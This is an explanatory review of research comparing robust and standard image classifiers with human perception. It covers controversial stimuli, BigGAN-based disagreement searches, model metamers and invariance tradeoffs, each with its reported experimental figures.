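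Suppose a neuron responds only to a broad feature, with a weight of 1. The fitted model gives that feature the same weight but also gives a weight of 5 to a fine feature. In natural images, the broad feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the fine one 0.01. If the two vary independently, the correlation between predicted and actual responses is still above 0.99. But a step of length 1 along the model's weights raises the prediction by 5.1 and the neuron's actual response by only 0.2, because the step changes the fine feature by 0.98 and the broad one by only 0.2.

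This is the same geometry as the tilted decision boundary, with a neuron in place of a class. It also explains why, as Wang and colleagues report, some models that fail to control neurons can still predict which of the other models' images will work. In the example, the faulty model predicts correctly for an image that changes only the broad feature, because the wrong weight applies to a feature that hasn't changed.

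The theory alone does not explain why adversarial training helps. One likely reason is that a robust network responds less to faint, fine patterns, which would leave the fitted model fewer misleading features to use. Wang and colleagues found that models that failed at control tended to add fine detail to the images, and that this detail had less effect on the neurons.

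## Images chosen to make robust models and people disagree

Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations that follow a robust model's gradient also change how people classify images. But this is a weak test of whether the model and people share class boundaries, because the model's gradient alone determines how each image is changed. The model and people could agree on the resulting images but disagree on others.

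In a linear example, suppose people score an image x for "bird" over "dog" by h·x, while a robust model scores it by (h + e)·x. The vectors h and e are perpendicular and have length 1, with h representing the features people use and e representing patterns that only the model uses. A step of length s along the model's gradient raises people's score by about 0.71s, so a long enough step always changes their answer from "dog" to "bird". But the two decision boundaries meet at an angle of 45°, so the model and people disagree on a quarter of all inputs if these are spread evenly in every direction. Such inputs are easy to find deliberately. From a point where both scores are zero, moving by 1 along e and by 0.5 against h gives a score of 0.5 from the model ("bird") and −0.5 from people ("dog").

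### Setting two models against each other

In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) searched systematically for such images. A controversial stimulus is an image for which two models confidently give different answers. At least one model must be wrong, whatever the right answer is, so the method doesn't need the usual assumption that a perturbation leaves the true class unchanged.

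If model A should detect class a and model B class b, the search maximizes

min{ p_A(a), 1 − p_A(b), p_B(b), 1 − p_B(a) }

where p_A(a) is the probability, according to model A, that the image contains class a. Suppose A gives 0.9 for a 7 and 0.05 for a 3, while B gives 0.8 for a 3 and 0.1 for a 7. The score is then 0.8, the smallest of the four values. Golan and colleagues started from random noise, so anything recognizable in the final image had to come from the models.

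They made 720 of these images for nine MNIST models and 840 for seven CIFAR-10 models, splitting the 840 into two batches of 420. Thirty people rated the digits and 60 rated the small photographs, 30 for each batch. For every image, people rated how probable each of the ten classes was, and they could rate several classes highly. The table shows the average correlation between a model's probabilities and one person's ratings.

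| Kind of model | MNIST, controversial | MNIST, test images | CIFAR-10, controversial | CIFAR-10, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.43 to 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.16 to 0.21 | 0.80 to 0.89 |
| Robust, ℓ∞ | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Robust, ℓ2 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Best model that also learns what images look like | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.83 |

When both models were standard, the images usually looked meaningless. When one was robust, people could often make out that model's target class and tended to choose it. The exception was the ℓ∞ model for MNIST, which matched people's judgments no better than some of the standard models did.

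The models in the last row are a set of generative networks, one per digit, and the energy-based classifier of Grathwohl and colleagues. On controversial CIFAR-10 images, the energy-based classifier had no significant advantage over the robust models. No model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other people's ratings did.

Two features of the CIFAR-10 experiment make the robust models' 0.34 hard to interpret. Each model was a target for only 120 of the 420 images in a batch, so the figure mostly reflects images made to separate other models. The instructions also told people that every image contained hints of at least one class, because some people in a pilot had given every image except real photographs a zero. Ratings of unrecognizable images may therefore be little more than guesses.

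Reznik, Golan and colleagues note that images chosen to make two robust models disagree were often unrecognizable. A model that confidently labels such an image clearly differs from people. But classifiers learn to tell classes apart, not objects from non-objects, so these images reveal little about where the boundary between two classes lies.

### Four robust ImageNet models

To get images that people could classify, Reznik and colleagues searched among the outputs of BigGAN instead of among all possible arrangements of pixels. They used four robust models, all trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255: the convolutional networks ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and the transformers ViT-B and Swin-L. The search had four steps.

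1. Pick two models and give each a target class, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other.
2. Draw 22 random inputs for the GAN. Each consists of 128 noise values and two weights that set the mix of the two classes.
3. Score each resulting image x by −log p_A(lion | x) − log p_B(race car | x), which is close to zero only if both models are confident in their targets.
4. Shift the random distribution toward the best inputs and go back to step 2, for up to 500 rounds.

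The search uses no gradients, so obfuscated gradients cannot distort its results. The eight classes were two vehicles that fly or float, two that drive, and four animals. Three images for each combination of six model pairs and 56 ordered class pairs gave 1,008 images. All contained object-like shapes, although some were hard to name.

Sixty people each judged 168 images, and every image received ten judgments. With no time limit, they chose between the two target classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how often different predictors matched one person's choice.

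| Predictor | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four models | Those that target the model | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Each of the four models | Those that target two other models | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| 17 further robust models | All | 60.7% to 73.2%, average 67.3% |
| Another person | All | 81.3% on average |
| Majority of the nine other people | Those that target a given model | 85.0% to 86.8% |

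The targeted models did no better on images that people found clear. When all ten people gave the same answer, the models matched it 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. The models matched 48.0% to 52.6% of the choices that people were certain about, while the majority answer of the other people matched about 93%.

A measure that also takes confidence into account, on a scale from −1 to 1, showed a weak relationship for the two convolutional networks. They scored 0.10 and 0.15, both significantly above zero. The two transformers' scores did not differ significantly from zero.

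Among the 17 further models, whose accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 38.8% to 61.4%, agreement with people did not correlate significantly with robustness, clean accuracy or size. With only 17 models, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to be significant, so robustness could still have a moderate benefit.

### How much the design determines the result

Part of the near-chance result follows from the design. The two targeted models always give different answers, and people must choose one of those answers, so every choice matches exactly one model. The four models' agreement rates must therefore average 50%.

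But the design does not force each model to score 50%. If one of the four had matched people about as well as people match each other, it would have scored around 86% and the other three would have averaged 38%. Reznik and colleagues confirmed this with a simulation. They generated answers from one model's predictions, adding enough randomness to make them as inconsistent as real people's answers. That model then agreed with 85.5% to 87.9% of the answers, depending on which of the four they used.

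The simulation shows that none of the four models classifies these images as people do, but it doesn't show how common the disagreements are. Suppose two models each agree with people on 99% of BigGAN's images and are wrong about a different 1%. The search looks only for images on which the models differ, and exactly one model is wrong about each of those. If the two models' errors are equally easy to find, people will agree with each model half the time, just as they would if both models were wrong far more often.

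The 17 additional models give a fairer comparison because nobody chose the images to fool them. They still agreed with people 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with one another. This gap is probably larger than it would be on ordinary photographs, because it was measured only on images that robust models classify differently.

No search had targeted people, which gave them another advantage over the four targeted models. One search can require 11,000 evaluations, far more than any person could provide, so Reznik and colleagues can't tell whether individual people have similar weaknesses. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) proposes that people also disagree about images generated along networks' class boundaries. If so, the boundaries of networks and people partly coincide, since people wouldn't disagree about an image that was clear to all of them.

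All the models Reznik and colleagues tested had been developed for an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, whereas Gaziv and colleagues used models with ℓ2 budgets. The norm mattered in the MNIST experiment, where the ℓ2 model was much closer to people than the ℓ∞ one. The results from Reznik and colleagues show that robust training is not enough to match human boundaries. They tested no standard models, so the results don't show whether robust training brings models closer to those boundaries. The CIFAR-10 correlations, 0.34 for robust models and at most 0.21 for standard ones, suggest that it does.

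### Images that a model treats as equivalent

Another way to compare models with people is to look for images that a model can't tell apart. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started from noise and changed it until a chosen layer of the network responded almost as it did to a photograph. The search minimized

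‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A is the layer's response to the photograph and A′ its response to the new image. The result is a model metamer. They kept only metamers that the model put in the same class as the photograph. If the model ignores the same differences as people do, people should recognize the same object in both.

In each experiment, about 20 people saw images for 300 milliseconds and chose among 16 classes. They did little better than chance on metamers from the late layers of standard models, many of which looked like noise. Metamers from adversarially trained models were significantly easier to recognize in every case, but those from late layers were still harder than photographs.

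Training on random perturbations of the same size did not help. This is consistent with the results for randomized smoothing, which uses much stronger noise. On an ImageNet image, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 has an ℓ2 norm of about 194, while the adversarial budgets here were around 3.

The degree of robustness again mattered less than expected. Robustness and recognizability correlated at 0.73 across 26 standard and adversarially trained models, but this mostly reflected the difference between the two groups. Among 25 adversarially trained models, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

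Feather and colleagues also showed each model's metamers to the other models. Like people, other networks could not recognize most late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet-50, but they recognized more of those from robust models. Across models and layers, people recognized the same metamers that other networks did. Much of the mismatch between models and people therefore comes from quirks of individual networks, some of which adversarial training removes.

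In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) asked people an easier question about similar images: whether each looked more like the original photograph or the noise from which the search had started. People picked the photograph 99.5% of the time for a robust ImageNet ResNet-50, compared with 5.3% for a standard one. Even a distorted object looks more like a photograph than like noise, so these figures are compatible with the imperfect recognition that Feather and colleagues found. Architecture also made a large difference. On CIFAR-10, people picked the original for 96.0% of a robust ResNet-18's images but only 38.8% of a robust VGG-16's, although the two models were about equally robust.

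Nanda and colleagues then changed the search to favor images that look different from the photograph according to LPIPS. In an automated version of the same test, the robust ResNet-50's success rate fell from 51% to 14%, and a robust ResNet-18's fell from 42% to 0.3%. No people judged these images, and the automated test also relied on LPIPS, which the search had exploited. The automated test had already underestimated human judgments in the original test. The true drop is therefore uncertain, but the result fits the pattern in the controversial images that robust models agree with people much less when images are chosen to make them disagree.

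### Why perturbations still carry over to people

The linear example can explain both the successful perturbations and the near-chance agreement. Suppose two robust models score images by (h + e₁)·x and (h + e₂)·x, where e₁ and e₂ are patterns that only one of them uses. A perturbation made with the first model follows h + e₁, which includes the features people use. A search that raises the first model's score and lowers the second's follows the difference:

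(h + e₁) − (h + e₂) = e₁ − e₂

The human features cancel and people's scores stay the same, so people side with each model about equally often. A third model still has h in common with people. If its own patterns are unrelated to those of the other two models, it would agree with people on 75% of these images. The measured figures for models that were not targets are slightly lower, at 64.6% to 72.0%.

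In this example, two models agree on fewer inputs than a model and people do. Reznik and colleagues found agreement of about 67% in both cases. Inconsistency among people explains some of the difference, but robust models may also share patterns that people don't use. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) supports the second explanation. The average similarity between robust networks with different architectures was 0.69, but adversarial training did not make them more similar to V4 and IT, two visual areas of the macaque brain.

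Robust training can leave such patterns in place because it constrains a model only near its training images. For the four ImageNet models, it covered photographs with each pixel value changed by at most 4/255, and BigGAN's images can lie far outside that range. The regions that robust models assign to a class also have many more dimensions than natural images do, so they can contain many images that people would label differently. A large-budget perturbation also goes outside the constrained range, but it starts from a photograph, keeps much of it, and at first follows a gradient that training has shaped.

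Robust training can misplace the boundary between classes even for changes no larger than those used in training. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes that alter the digit people see but not the model's prediction. An ℓ∞ change of 0.4 can fade a white stroke to 0.6 and lighten a black background to 0.4, which sometimes turns one digit into another. Their automated method found the closest training image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations, and moved the original toward it. They also made some changes by hand.

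One of the models provably kept its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. It agreed with people on 60% of the automatically altered digits and only 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee still held, but the original label was often no longer right. Tramèr and colleagues found that more robust models disagreed with people more often on such images. Training a model to resist larger changes therefore doesn't necessarily bring its boundaries closer to human ones.

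Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to model what images of each class look like, which would also constrain how they label images very different from the training photographs. The best models in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments did this, but nobody has tested whether it brings class boundaries closer to people's on ImageNet.
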